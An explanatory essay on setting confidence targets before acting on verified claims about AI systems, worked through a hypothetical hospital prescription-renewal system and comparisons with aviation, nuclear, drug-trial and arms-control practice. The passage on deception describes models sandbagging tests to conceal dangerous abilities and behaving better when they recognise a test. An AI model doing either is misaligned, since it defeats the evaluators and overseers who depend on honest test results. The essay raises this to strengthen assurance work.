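# How much assurance is enough before acting on verified claims about AI systems

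## What it means to act on a verified claim

A verified claim about an AI system is a statement that has passed a specified check, such as a test, an audit or a proof. Every check leaves some chance that the claim is false, so anyone who wants to use the system must still decide whether to act on the claim. How much assurance is enough depends on the size of that chance and on what happens if the claim is false. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and car electronics have worked on this problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it in AI comes from them.

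### A claim, a check and a decision

A hypothetical hospital group is deciding whether to switch on an AI system that would renew prescriptions without a doctor's review. The claim is that the system makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals. The check on that claim could be a trial in which doctors review a sample of the system's renewals, or an outside audit of the company that sells the system.

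It helps to consider the claim, the check and the decision separately, because each can go wrong on its own. A claim can be true but too weak to justify acting on it. A check can be done carefully but test a different claim from the one that matters. A decision can be right given what people knew at the time and still end badly, so a bad outcome alone doesn't show that someone decided badly.

A "verified" claim has been verified by some method, under some assumptions, and the word leaves both out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, with sample wording for the conclusion an auditor could honestly reach at each level. At the lowest level, the auditor reports having found no evidence, in a three-week evaluation, that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.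 The auditor also states that access was through an API, an interface for sending the system inputs and reading its outputs. This conclusion is much weaker than "the system cannot help with cyberattacks". According to the paper, an audit of this kind cannot detect abilities that only sophisticated prompting would bring out, or gaps between a company's documents and what its staff actually do.

Such conclusions also become outdated. A finding that was accurate when it was made can mislead within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it, or if users start using it in new ways. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds.

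Even a recent finding usually concerns something slightly different from what the decision-maker wants to know. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes the "measured" claim from the "useful" one. In the renewals example, the measured claim is that doctors reviewed a sample of last year's renewals and found no dangerous error, while the useful claim is that the system will make very few dangerous errors next year across all the group's patients. Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of why the sample represents future cases. Engineers can cite such theories for conventional software, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that they are mostly missing for AI because nobody understands in detail how a large learned model works. Evaluators therefore rely on random testing and red-teaming (attacking the system on purpose to find failures), which,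 they say, "deliver very low confidence". Both describe themselves as outsiders to AI, and their benchmark is flight control software, a very demanding standard. But the gap between the measured and useful claims exists in the renewals example even under a more lenient standard.

### The probability in the claim and the confidence in the claim

The hospital group's claim of fewer than 1 dangerous error in 10,000 renewals includes a probability that describes the system. Confidence is the probability that a decision-maker gives to the claim being true, and it reflects how good the grounds for the claim are. The error rate alone doesn't justify 99.99% confidence in the claim, because the vendor could have made the figure up.

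*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between a claim and confidence in that claim. A forecaster expects sun all day tomorrow. In the past, it was not sunny on 1 in 20 of the days when she forecast sun. If that record is a fair guide to her future forecasts, she can say that it is likely to be sunny and that she is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasoning behind it, and it is separate from the forecast even when the forecast is itself a probability.

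Safety engineers report the same two things, how safe a system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby say that an assurance case, the file of argument and evidence for a critical system, should give both. For an aircraft system, the first might be a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour and the second might be 95% confidence, which they interpret as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

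A developer can trade the strength of a safety claim against confidence in the argument for it. Barrett and colleagues treat the belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of both, and describe two strategies. The developer can make a very strong claim, for instance that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in the argument. Or it can claim only that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than some percentage, and support that claim better. Similarly, the hospital's vendor could promise fewer than 1 dangerous error in a million renewals on weak evidence, or fewer than 1 in 1,000 on strong evidence, and it isn't obvious which offer the hospital should prefer.

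The weather analogy is limited because a forecaster finds out each day whether she was right, so her 95% comes from counting. The hospital group will make this decision perhaps once, about a system with no long history, so it has no such record. Its confidence will have to come largely from judgement about the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby assign the failure rate to the methods of reliability analysis and the confidence figure to "expert judgment and associated techniques". The confidence figure is therefore softer than the failure rate, but it is still necessary, since anyone who switches the system on is acting as if their confidence were high enough, whether or not they wrote it down.

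Confidence in a claim also doesn't establish how far off the claim would be if it were false. The hospital's claim would be false whether dangerous errors occurred in one of every 9,000 renewals or one of every 90.

### Where the remaining doubt comes from

Doubt can remain after a check for several reasons, and the reason matters because more of the same checking reliably reduces only one of the four kinds of doubt described below.

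A review can miss a dangerous system because it covers too few cases. Suppose doctors review 500 of the system's renewals and find no dangerous error. A system that made one dangerous error in every 1,000 renewals, ten times worse than the claim allows, would more likely than not have produced the same result. The remedy is to review more renewals, because if the sample is fair, each further batch without a dangerous error makes it less plausible that the system is this bad.

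**Model uncertainty** is doubt about whether the check used an accurate description of the system and its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby write that accidents involving modern aircraft have come from problems in the safety requirements, and none from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers show that a system meets those requirements. They cite the fatal crashes of Boeing 737s fitted with MCAS, an automatic function that could push the nose down. The people responsible had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor, and the system would have passed further verification against the same requirements. The hospital would face a similar problem if it drew its test sample from adult patients at one site and then used the system on children at another. Reviewing ten times as many adults would not reduce this doubt. Somebody has to notice that the sample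 contains no children, which takes a different kind of work from reviewing renewals.

**Logical uncertainty** is doubt about what follows from what one already knows. Few people could say whether the ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi is even, although the definition of pi fixes the answer and no observation of the world would help. In practice, this means doubt about whether a proof or calculation is correct. If the hospital's statistician has used the wrong formula to turn test results into an error rate, neither collecting more results nor rerunning the spreadsheet will fix the mistake. Having a colleague work out the rate independently by another method would help much more.

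**Deception** covers the possibility that someone, or the system itself, is trying to defeat the check. A vendor might give auditors a more careful version of the model than the one it sells. In the scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues, auditors at the lowest level largely trust the company's statements. At the second level, they confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the highest level is meant to rule out serious deception by a determined company, and it was not yet technically or organisationally feasible when they wrote in January 2026. The model itself might also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called "sandbagging", for example to conceal a dangerous ability. A model that can recognise tests could also behave better in them than it does elsewhere. In either case, even a thousand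 more passes would add almost no assurance, because an honest system and a deceptive one would both pass.

Repeating the same tests does not help with the last three, but a fresh look at the assumptions, an independent derivation, or deeper access to the system and the company behind it can. A large number of tests is therefore a poor guide to overall confidence until we know what the testers assumed.

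### Safety cases and the missing standard

Engineers in high-risk industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations of 1992 required safety cases for offshore energy installations. The practice has since spread to other fields, including healthcare and high-rise buildings, and from about 2024 to the most capable AI models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their published safety frameworks.

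A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports those with evidence. The hospital's main claim might rest on three smaller ones: that dangerous errors were rare in the sample, that the sample resembles future patients, and that the reviewing doctors would have spotted any dangerous error. A defeater is a specific reason why a step might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack. A pharmacist's report of several dangerous renewals last week attacks the claim directly, news that the reviewing doctors were skimming attacks the evidence, and the absence of children from the sample attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. The builders of the case try to answer each defeater, and they either fix the problems they cannot answer or knowingly accept them as residual doubt. The finished argument can be scored, but even without a score it shows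 readers which steps they could challenge.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. In their view, an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it passed its tests, whereas AI safety cases tend to argue from tests of a finished model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic worry in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and because the technology changes so fast, a tidy argument may create a false sense of safety. That seems right, but it is more a reason to be less confident in the argument than a reason not to write it down, since an unwritten argument has the same blind spots and they are harder to find.

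In older industries, standards help determine how much assurance a safety case needs. ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software both tie the rigour of the assurance work to the level of risk, so a team that knows how dangerous a failure would be can look up how thorough it has to be. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), which left developers to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

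That was in February 2025, and Feakins and colleagues still described such standards as lacking in March 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to set risk thresholds with a safety margin for uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave the margin out. They point out that in aviation, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not the individual company. In November, Martino Lena (2026) observed in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that AI companies decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions.

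Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. According to press reports summarized in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for certifying outside auditors. It would operate without government oversight, and its enforcement powers are still unspecified. A common testing procedure would help, but how sure a particular user needs to be before relying on the result would still depend on what that user stands to lose.

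### What the hospital group stands to gain and lose

For the invented hospital group, the stakes are as follows.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Let the system renew prescriptions** | Gain of 2 million dollars | Loss of 98 million dollars |
| **Keep the doctor's check** | 0 | 0 |

The claim is true if the system makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals. A system just inside that limit would still make nearly 100 dangerous errors in a million renewals. The gain of 2 million dollars already subtracts the harm from those errors.

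The figures rest on two simplifications that a real hospital could not make. They assume the same damage whenever the claim is false, although a system that narrowly misses the limit would do far less damage than one that misses it by a factor of a hundred. They also set the value of keeping the doctor's check at zero, as the baseline for comparison, although a doctor's time has other uses and doctors make dangerous errors too.

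## Setting the confidence target from the cost of being wrong

The hospital group should work out its confidence target before it looks at any test results. The target is the lowest confidence at which switching the system on beats keeping the doctor's check, and it follows from the gains and losses in the table above. If the group saw the results first, it would be tempted to pick a target they already met.

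### The formula

Call the group's confidence in the claim *p*. Let *B* be the gain from switching the system on if the claim is true, and *L* the loss from switching it on if the claim is false. The group gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected gain from acting is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Keeping the doctor's check is worth zero, so acting is better whenever *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*L* + *B*) > *L*, and dividing by *L* + *B* gives the rule:

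**act when *p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).**

For the hospital group, the break-even confidence is 98 / (98 + 2), or 98%. At that level, the expected gain (98% of 2 million dollars) and the expected loss (2% of 98 million dollars) are both 1.96 million dollars. If the group switches the system on at 95% confidence, it should expect to lose 3 million dollars, while at 99% it should expect to gain 1 million.

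The target depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. A small clinic that stood to gain 20,000 dollars or lose 980,000 would have the same 98% target as the hospital. If the hospital's possible loss were ten times larger, at 980 million dollars, its target would rise to 99.8%. The doubt the group could tolerate would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and reaching that level could take far more work.

The confidence target is lower if not acting also does harm. Suppose some patients run out of medicine while they wait for a doctor's review, which adds a cost of 8 million dollars that the table left out. Compared with leaving the system off, switching it on then gains 10 million dollars if the claim is true and loses 90 million if it is false, so the target drops to 90%. A group that assumes that leaving the system off is safe will therefore ask for too much assurance. In a region with almost no doctors,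 the harm from waiting could exceed 98 million dollars, and the group should then switch the system on even if it is sure the claim is false.

The formula treats every dollar alike. If a loss of 98 million would bankrupt the group, it is worse than 49 losses of 2 million, and the group should enter a larger figure for *L*. The group could also try to lower the loss, such as by starting with a few patients, which a later section covers.

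*p* has to reflect every kind of doubt about the claim. A statistician's "95% confidence" in an error rate usually accounts only for random sampling variation, not for model uncertainty, logical uncertainty or deception.

### What institutions put limits on

Few institutions set their requirements this way. Most fix a maximum level of risk and say much less about how sure anyone must be that a system stays below it.

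IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Engineers work out how much the system has to reduce the risk, then choose one of four "safety integrity levels", each defined by a range of failure rates.

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when needed (rarely used systems) | Dangerous failures per hour (systems in frequent or constant use) |
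|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

These bands limit the risk. The standard requires a stated statistical confidence for some hardware failure data, and it recommends more rigorous development methods at higher levels. Those methods should make engineers more confident in the result, but engineers can't derive an overall confidence figure from them.

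Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is also a limit on risk and doesn't include a required level of confidence. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the United States it applies per flight-hour to failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

British regulators combine fixed limits with a judgement about cost. In the nuclear industry, they treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. These rules don't specify how confident the operator must be in its risk estimate.

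Most frontier AI developers have set thresholds for what a model can do. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add safeguards or stop. These thresholds do not limit risk directly or specify how confident the developer must be. Ziosi and colleagues object that they mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect circumstances that affect its likelihood, such as who might attack and how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because the company refers to "severe harm" and "acceptable" risk without defining either. It recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. Other researchers have proposed quantitative risk tiers based on detailed harm scenarios. These tiers would limit risk directly, as aviation's limits do,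 but developers would still need to decide how confident to be that a model was within them.

The hospital example includes both a limit on risk (fewer than 1 dangerous error in 10,000 renewals) and a required confidence level (98%). If an institution publishes only the limit, whoever signs the approval chooses the confidence level.

### Drug trials

In a conventional trial for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an ineffective drug should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. This limit, called the significance level, is usually the same whether the drug treats a mild illness or a fatal one.

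In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the significance level that would minimize expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the conventional level. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By their calculation, the conventional level is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

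An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, shows how the calculation works. They measured harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving an ineffective drug does 0.07 of harm to each patient, an estimate of the average harm from medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug does harm equal to the severity of the disease, taken from national data on deaths and disability: 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assumed before the trial that each drug had a 50% chance of working, and then searched for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm, including harm to the trial's patients and harm from delay.

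The hospital's formula converts these harms into confidence targets. *L* is the 0.07 from side effects, and *B* is the harm an effective drug would prevent. For pancreatic cancer the target is 0.07 / 0.78, or about 9%, so a regulator should approve even a drug that probably doesn't work, if its chance of working is at least that high. For prostate cancer the target is 0.07 / 0.12, or about 58%.

The significance level is the chance that an ineffective drug passes, but confidence that a drug works also depends on how plausible it was before the trial. So a best significance level of 27.9%, the 2015 figure for pancreatic cancer, doesn't mean that the regulator needs 72.1% confidence. If only one candidate in ten worked, the regulator would need stronger trial results to reach the same 9%.

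Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find the kind of disease for which the conventional 2.5% would be best. It would have to be rare and mild, with roughly 15,000 to 25,000 patients and a severity of 0.02 to 0.04. None of the 25 leading causes of death they examined fits that description.

The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. The model treats every drug's side effects as equally harmful, although some cancer drugs are far more toxic than others. It also assumes that an ineffective drug harms people only through side effects, when some patients might give up a better treatment to take it. Correcting either assumption could raise the 9% considerably, but only a very large correction would make a single error rate right for both cancers.

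The FDA has begun to consider stating the required confidence directly. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft it issued in January, describes trials that succeed if the probability of a large enough benefit exceeds a chosen figure. The company and the regulator would have to decide in each case whether the remaining chance of an ineffective drug was small enough. One option in the draft is to choose the figure that minimises expected loss, the same principle as the hospital's formula.

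### Arms control

Arms-control negotiators have argued for decades over how much verification is enough. In the 1970s the US government wanted verification of its treaties with the Soviet Union to be "adequate". The Reagan administration then required it to be "effective", which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes as a stricter test that gave more weight to on-site inspection.

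The definitions of "effective" and "adequate" verification were surprisingly close. The New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes Paul Nitze, a US negotiator in the 1980s, who considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. In *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985), written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Allan Krass defended almost the same test as the only workable standard of adequacy.

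The two camps disagreed about which violations were significant. Krass linked "adequate" to the doctrine that small changes hardly matter when both sides already have enormous arsenals, and "effective" to the view that even a slight advantage is worth having. In terms of the formula, they disagreed about *L*, so more inspections would not have settled the argument. The SALT agreements, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, received excellent compliance reports under three presidents, and then the Reagan administration rejected them on the same evidence.

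The size of *L* also depends on what a country can do once it discovers cheating. DeSutter (2010), in *Verification and the New START Treaty*, argued that cheating on that US-Russian treaty would be more dangerous because the United States lacked robust missile defences. On that reasoning, a well-defended country could accept weaker verification than an exposed one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary gives two detection probabilities for planning checks of nuclear accounts, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". Each is the chance of detecting a diversion of a given amount if one has happened. For plutonium, the amount that matters is 8 kilograms, roughly what a country might need to make a bomb. The agency usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, because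 inspectors have to investigate each alarm.

A detection probability is not the same as a limit on risk or a level of confidence. Suppose inspectors thought there was a 10% chance that a country had diverted plutonium. Ignoring false alarms, a clean result from checks with a 90% detection probability would make them about 99% confident that the country had not done so. With a 20% detection probability, they would be about 92% confident, barely more than the 90% they started with. Such weak checks may still be useful, because a 20% chance of discovery could deter a government with a lot to lose.

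The 2022 edition describes performance targets that the IAEA sets for each country after analysing how it could obtain material for a weapon. Like the drug-trial analysis, this ties the required checking to the particular case, but it is based on what a country could technically do, without judging what its government intends.

### Fixed limits or cost-benefit targets

The drug-trial results are a good argument for cost-benefit targets. A single error rate for every disease harms some patients through excessive caution and others through excessive haste. A single confidence target for every AI system would have the same problem, since 98% is needlessly strict for software that suggests appointment times and probably too lax for software that doses insulin unattended.

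People who prefer fixed limits worry about who chooses the numbers. If the vendor convinces the hospital group that the gain is 20 million dollars instead of 2 million, the target falls from 98% to 83% even though the system hasn't improved. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can quantify the harms.

Total risk can also rise gradually if each decision is compared only with the current alternative. Many AI developers assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. Each release can then look acceptable while total risk keeps growing. The hospital's formula has the same weakness, because *B* and *L* are both measured against the alternative. A fixed limit on total risk would prevent this.

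The people who gain from a decision are often not those who bear the loss. Suppose the hospital group would bear 18 million of the 98 million dollars, as compensation and legal costs, and patients would bear the other 80 million. If the group counted only its own money, its target would be 18 / 20, or 90%. At 92% confidence it would switch the system on and expect to gain 0.4 million dollars, even though the expected loss for the group and its patients together would be 6 million.

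Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the tolerable level of risk as a social and political question. They also point out that public tolerance doesn't depend only on the number of deaths. People seem to accept more risk of death from cars than from aircraft or trains, and one judgement is that they find a death caused by an autonomous vehicle 100 times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver. People disagree about whether a cost-benefit calculation should copy such preferences or correct them.

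Decision-makers can also bear more of the loss than everyone else and be too cautious as a result. Lehner and Yeo (2025) describe an invented example in *When is using AI the rational choice?* in which doctors use AI to look for cancer in medical images. On their scale, the AI raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40. But if a doctor misses a cancer that she would have found without the AI, investigators will probably discover this and blame her, whereas hardly anyone will notice the cancers that the AI helped her find. Subtracting the expected loss from that blame reduces the value to the clinic to 0.15. This is below the 0.18 it gets without the AI, so the clinic would do better to reject a tool that helps its patients.

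They compare this with the Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco. A 2023 study found that the robotaxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven taxis. About a week later, one dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another car, and California suspended the company's permit. This case is harder to interpret than the invented one, because the regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

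Fixed limits can be combined with cost-benefit targets, as in British nuclear regulation, which considers costs only when the risk is below a fixed ceiling. For the hospital, a patient representative could help set the limit of 1 dangerous error in 10,000, and the group could then include patients' losses in *L* when it calculates its confidence target. Combining the two methods doesn't settle whether large benefits for some people can justify less certainty about harm to others. The 9% target for pancreatic cancer is relatively easy to defend because the same patients bear the risk and receive the benefit. A low target would be much harder to defend for a frontier AI model that could harm people who never chose to use it.

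### When the possible loss is enormous

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He objected that the editors would have needed to be extremely sure that the risk was low, and could not have had the expertise for that. He did not claim to know that the risk was high.

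Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that we expect people to consider the consequences of their mistakes. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. In each case, the burden of proof depends on which error is more serious. Price concludes that it should be much heavier for people who want to set aside a possible catastrophe than for people who want to take it seriously.

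The hospital's formula gives a similar result. If the possible loss were $98 billion and the gain still $2 million, the group could tolerate only about a 1 in 49,000 chance that the claim was false. The section on mistakes in reasoning covers whether any argument can support that much confidence.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the rate is roughly 1 per 10 million flights, which he offers as "a very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The comparison is hard to apply because he doesn't say what corresponds to a flight. A risk of 1 in 10 million per year is very different from the same risk each time somebody uses a model. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI. A risk large enough to justify an investigation may not be large enough to justify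 abandoning a project, since that decision also depends on what people would lose.

The most serious objection to Price's principle is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can keep raising the number until the expected value favours paying. In the same way, someone could block almost any project by describing a terrible enough disaster, because a large enough *L* pushes the confidence target arbitrarily close to 100%.

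Price accepts that this objection is reasonable, and his practical answer is to consider the expertise of the people raising the concern. He cites the engineers who warned before the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* that cold weather could make its seals fail. They had designed the part and had data on it. He also argues that the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. He responds to the complaint that such probabilities are only guesses by arguing that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that someone who has to decide must work with rough estimates.

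This is a good defence of taking AI risk seriously, but it gives no general rule for when a probability is too small to count. Part of the answer is to estimate *L*, the expected loss if the claim is false, by multiplying the size of a disaster by the chance that a false claim would lead to it. A 98-billion-dollar disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of following from a false claim adds 98 million dollars to *L*. The group can therefore fairly ask anyone who proposes such a disaster how it would happen and how likely each step is. A mugger can still name a disaster large enough to outweigh any honest estimate of its probability, and philosophers have not agreed on what to do then. With AI, the more immediate difficulty is that leading scientists disagree widely about the probabilities, so two careful people could use the same formula and get very different targets.

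## Working out how much confidence testing can give

The hospital group needs 98% confidence that its system makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals. The most direct approach is to have doctors check a large random sample of renewals and hope they find no dangerous errors. Calculating the sample size is easy, but deciding how much confidence a clean result should give is harder, because it depends on what the group believed beforehand and on whether the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

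### The failure-free test rule

Suppose the system makes dangerous errors at a rate *r*. A randomly chosen renewal is free of them with probability 1 − *r*, so *n* renewals in a row are all free of them with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To support the claim at the 95% level, the group needs a sample so large that a system with rate *r* would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05.

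Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*). When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so

***n* ≈ 3 / *r*.**

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous errors is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 renewals without one. At 98% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 3.91, so the group needs about 39,100 renewals. At three minutes per review, doctors would spend nearly 2,000 hours checking them. The 500 clean reviews in the earlier example would support only a rate below about 1 in 170 at 95% confidence.

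The rule assumes that the sample fairly represents future renewals, that the system stays the same, and that the doctors catch every dangerous error. If the doctors miss half of these errors, the group needs twice as many reviews.

A good system can also easily fail a test that allows no dangerous errors. A system with an error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would have only a 14% chance of getting through 39,100 renewals without one. The group could allow one error, but it would then need about 58,300 reviews to reach the same level of confidence. It can't start again after each failure and count only the clean run at the end, because almost any system would eventually pass.

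### Why a 98% confidence level is not 98% confidence

The 98% confidence level describes the test, as the significance level does in a drug trial. It means a system at or above the limit would pass no more than 2% of the time.

Suppose 1,000 vendors each offer a renewal system. 100 of the systems never make a dangerous error, and the other 900 make one in 10,000 renewals on average, which is just enough to make the claim false. Each system goes through the 39,100-renewal test. All 100 good systems pass, and so do about 18 of the bad ones. Only 85% of the systems that pass are good, even though every one of them passed at the 98% level. If 900 of the 1,000 had been good, 99.8% of those that passed would be good.

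The group also needs a prior, the probability it gave to the claim before the test. This might come from the record of similar systems or from what the group knows about how the vendor built this one. Priors are subjective, but a group that treats the 98% level as 98% confidence has assumed one too, without choosing it or checking whether it is reasonable.

### Where testing runs out

The hospital's claim is modest by the standards of safety engineering. For the aviation figure of one failure per billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that nobody could establish such rates by testing.

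They also considered running several separately written programs and letting them vote. Each program could then be far less reliable than the whole system needs to be, provided that the programs fail independently. But separate teams often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing to the required precision that failures are independent would take as much testing as before. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly expect a separately developed backup to make an AI system considerably safer but to add much less to confidence, because engineers can't say how much safer the system is.

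In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much a prior could help. Someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees the system run for some time without failing, should expect about a 50% chance that it will run for that long again without failing. For the hospital, 39,100 clean renewals would give about a 50% chance that the next 39,100 are clean. A few thousand hours of testing could make an engineer confident in a billion hours of safe operation only if the engineer was nearly convinced before the testing began.

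Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least that safe would take 275 million miles without a death, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover in 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. A large commercial fleet covers the distance much faster, but it exposes passengers and pedestrians to the cars while the evidence is still being collected.

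These results concern testing alone, and all of them leave room for other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers who need much higher reliability must change how they develop and justify their systems, because more effort with everyday methods won't be enough.

### Adding other evidence with a cautious prior

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a clean test record with other evidence without overstating what the assessor knows. The assessor states the prior probability that the system is fault-free, meaning here that it never makes a dangerous error, and then makes the most pessimistic assumptions about everything else.

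Call this prior chance *f*. The group has no idea how to spread the remaining 1 − *f* over possible error rates, so it uses the spread that is least favourable to the claim. That spread puts all of the remaining probability at exactly 1 in 10,000, where a system is bad enough to make the claim false but as hard as possible to catch. After *n* clean renewals, the group's confidence in the claim is at least

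*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ).

Suppose the group has good grounds for 90% confidence that the system is fault-free, and then reviews 17,000 renewals without finding a dangerous error. A system with an error rate right at the limit would get through that many without one about 18% of the time, so the group's confidence is now at least 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.18), or 98%. The prior cuts the required testing by more than half. To reach the same 98% with a prior of 50%, the group would need about 38,900 clean renewals, and with a prior of 10%, about 60,900.

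Few people would believe that a language model never makes a dangerous error, and the method doesn't require them to. If the 90% refers instead to an error rate of at most 1 in a million, the group needs fewer than 200 extra renewals.

The method gives a weaker guarantee over the long run. After those 17,000 clean renewals, the guaranteed chance that the next million will also be free of dangerous errors is only about 91%, barely above the 90% the group started with. The worst case is a system with an error rate of around 1 in 240,000, which would usually pass the test and then make about four dangerous errors in a million renewals.

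The result therefore depends on whether the group's 90% confidence is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend that assessors build up such figures from the separate steps of a safety case, preferably by consensus. They add that assessors can combine these figures with a record of failure-free testing or early use to get credible worst-case estimates of long-term reliability. Engineers can support a high prior for conventional software by examining its design, but a 90% prior for a learned model would need unusually good support.

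### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale, since people query these models billions of times a day. When the expected number of failures in a sample is far below one, plain sampling almost always finds none. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that finding none doesn't show whether the probability is 1 in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller. Researchers have developed several ways to get more information from each sample, each relying on its own assumption.

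One approach is to measure how close each query came to producing a failure. A model may refuse a harmful request every time in a small test and still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this chance for each query in a small test set and used the ten riskiest queries to forecast the riskiest one in a much larger set. They used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. If the riskiest queries follow one of the theory's standard patterns, a suitably transformed measure of risk rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so researchers can fit a line to the ten points and extend it to larger sets.

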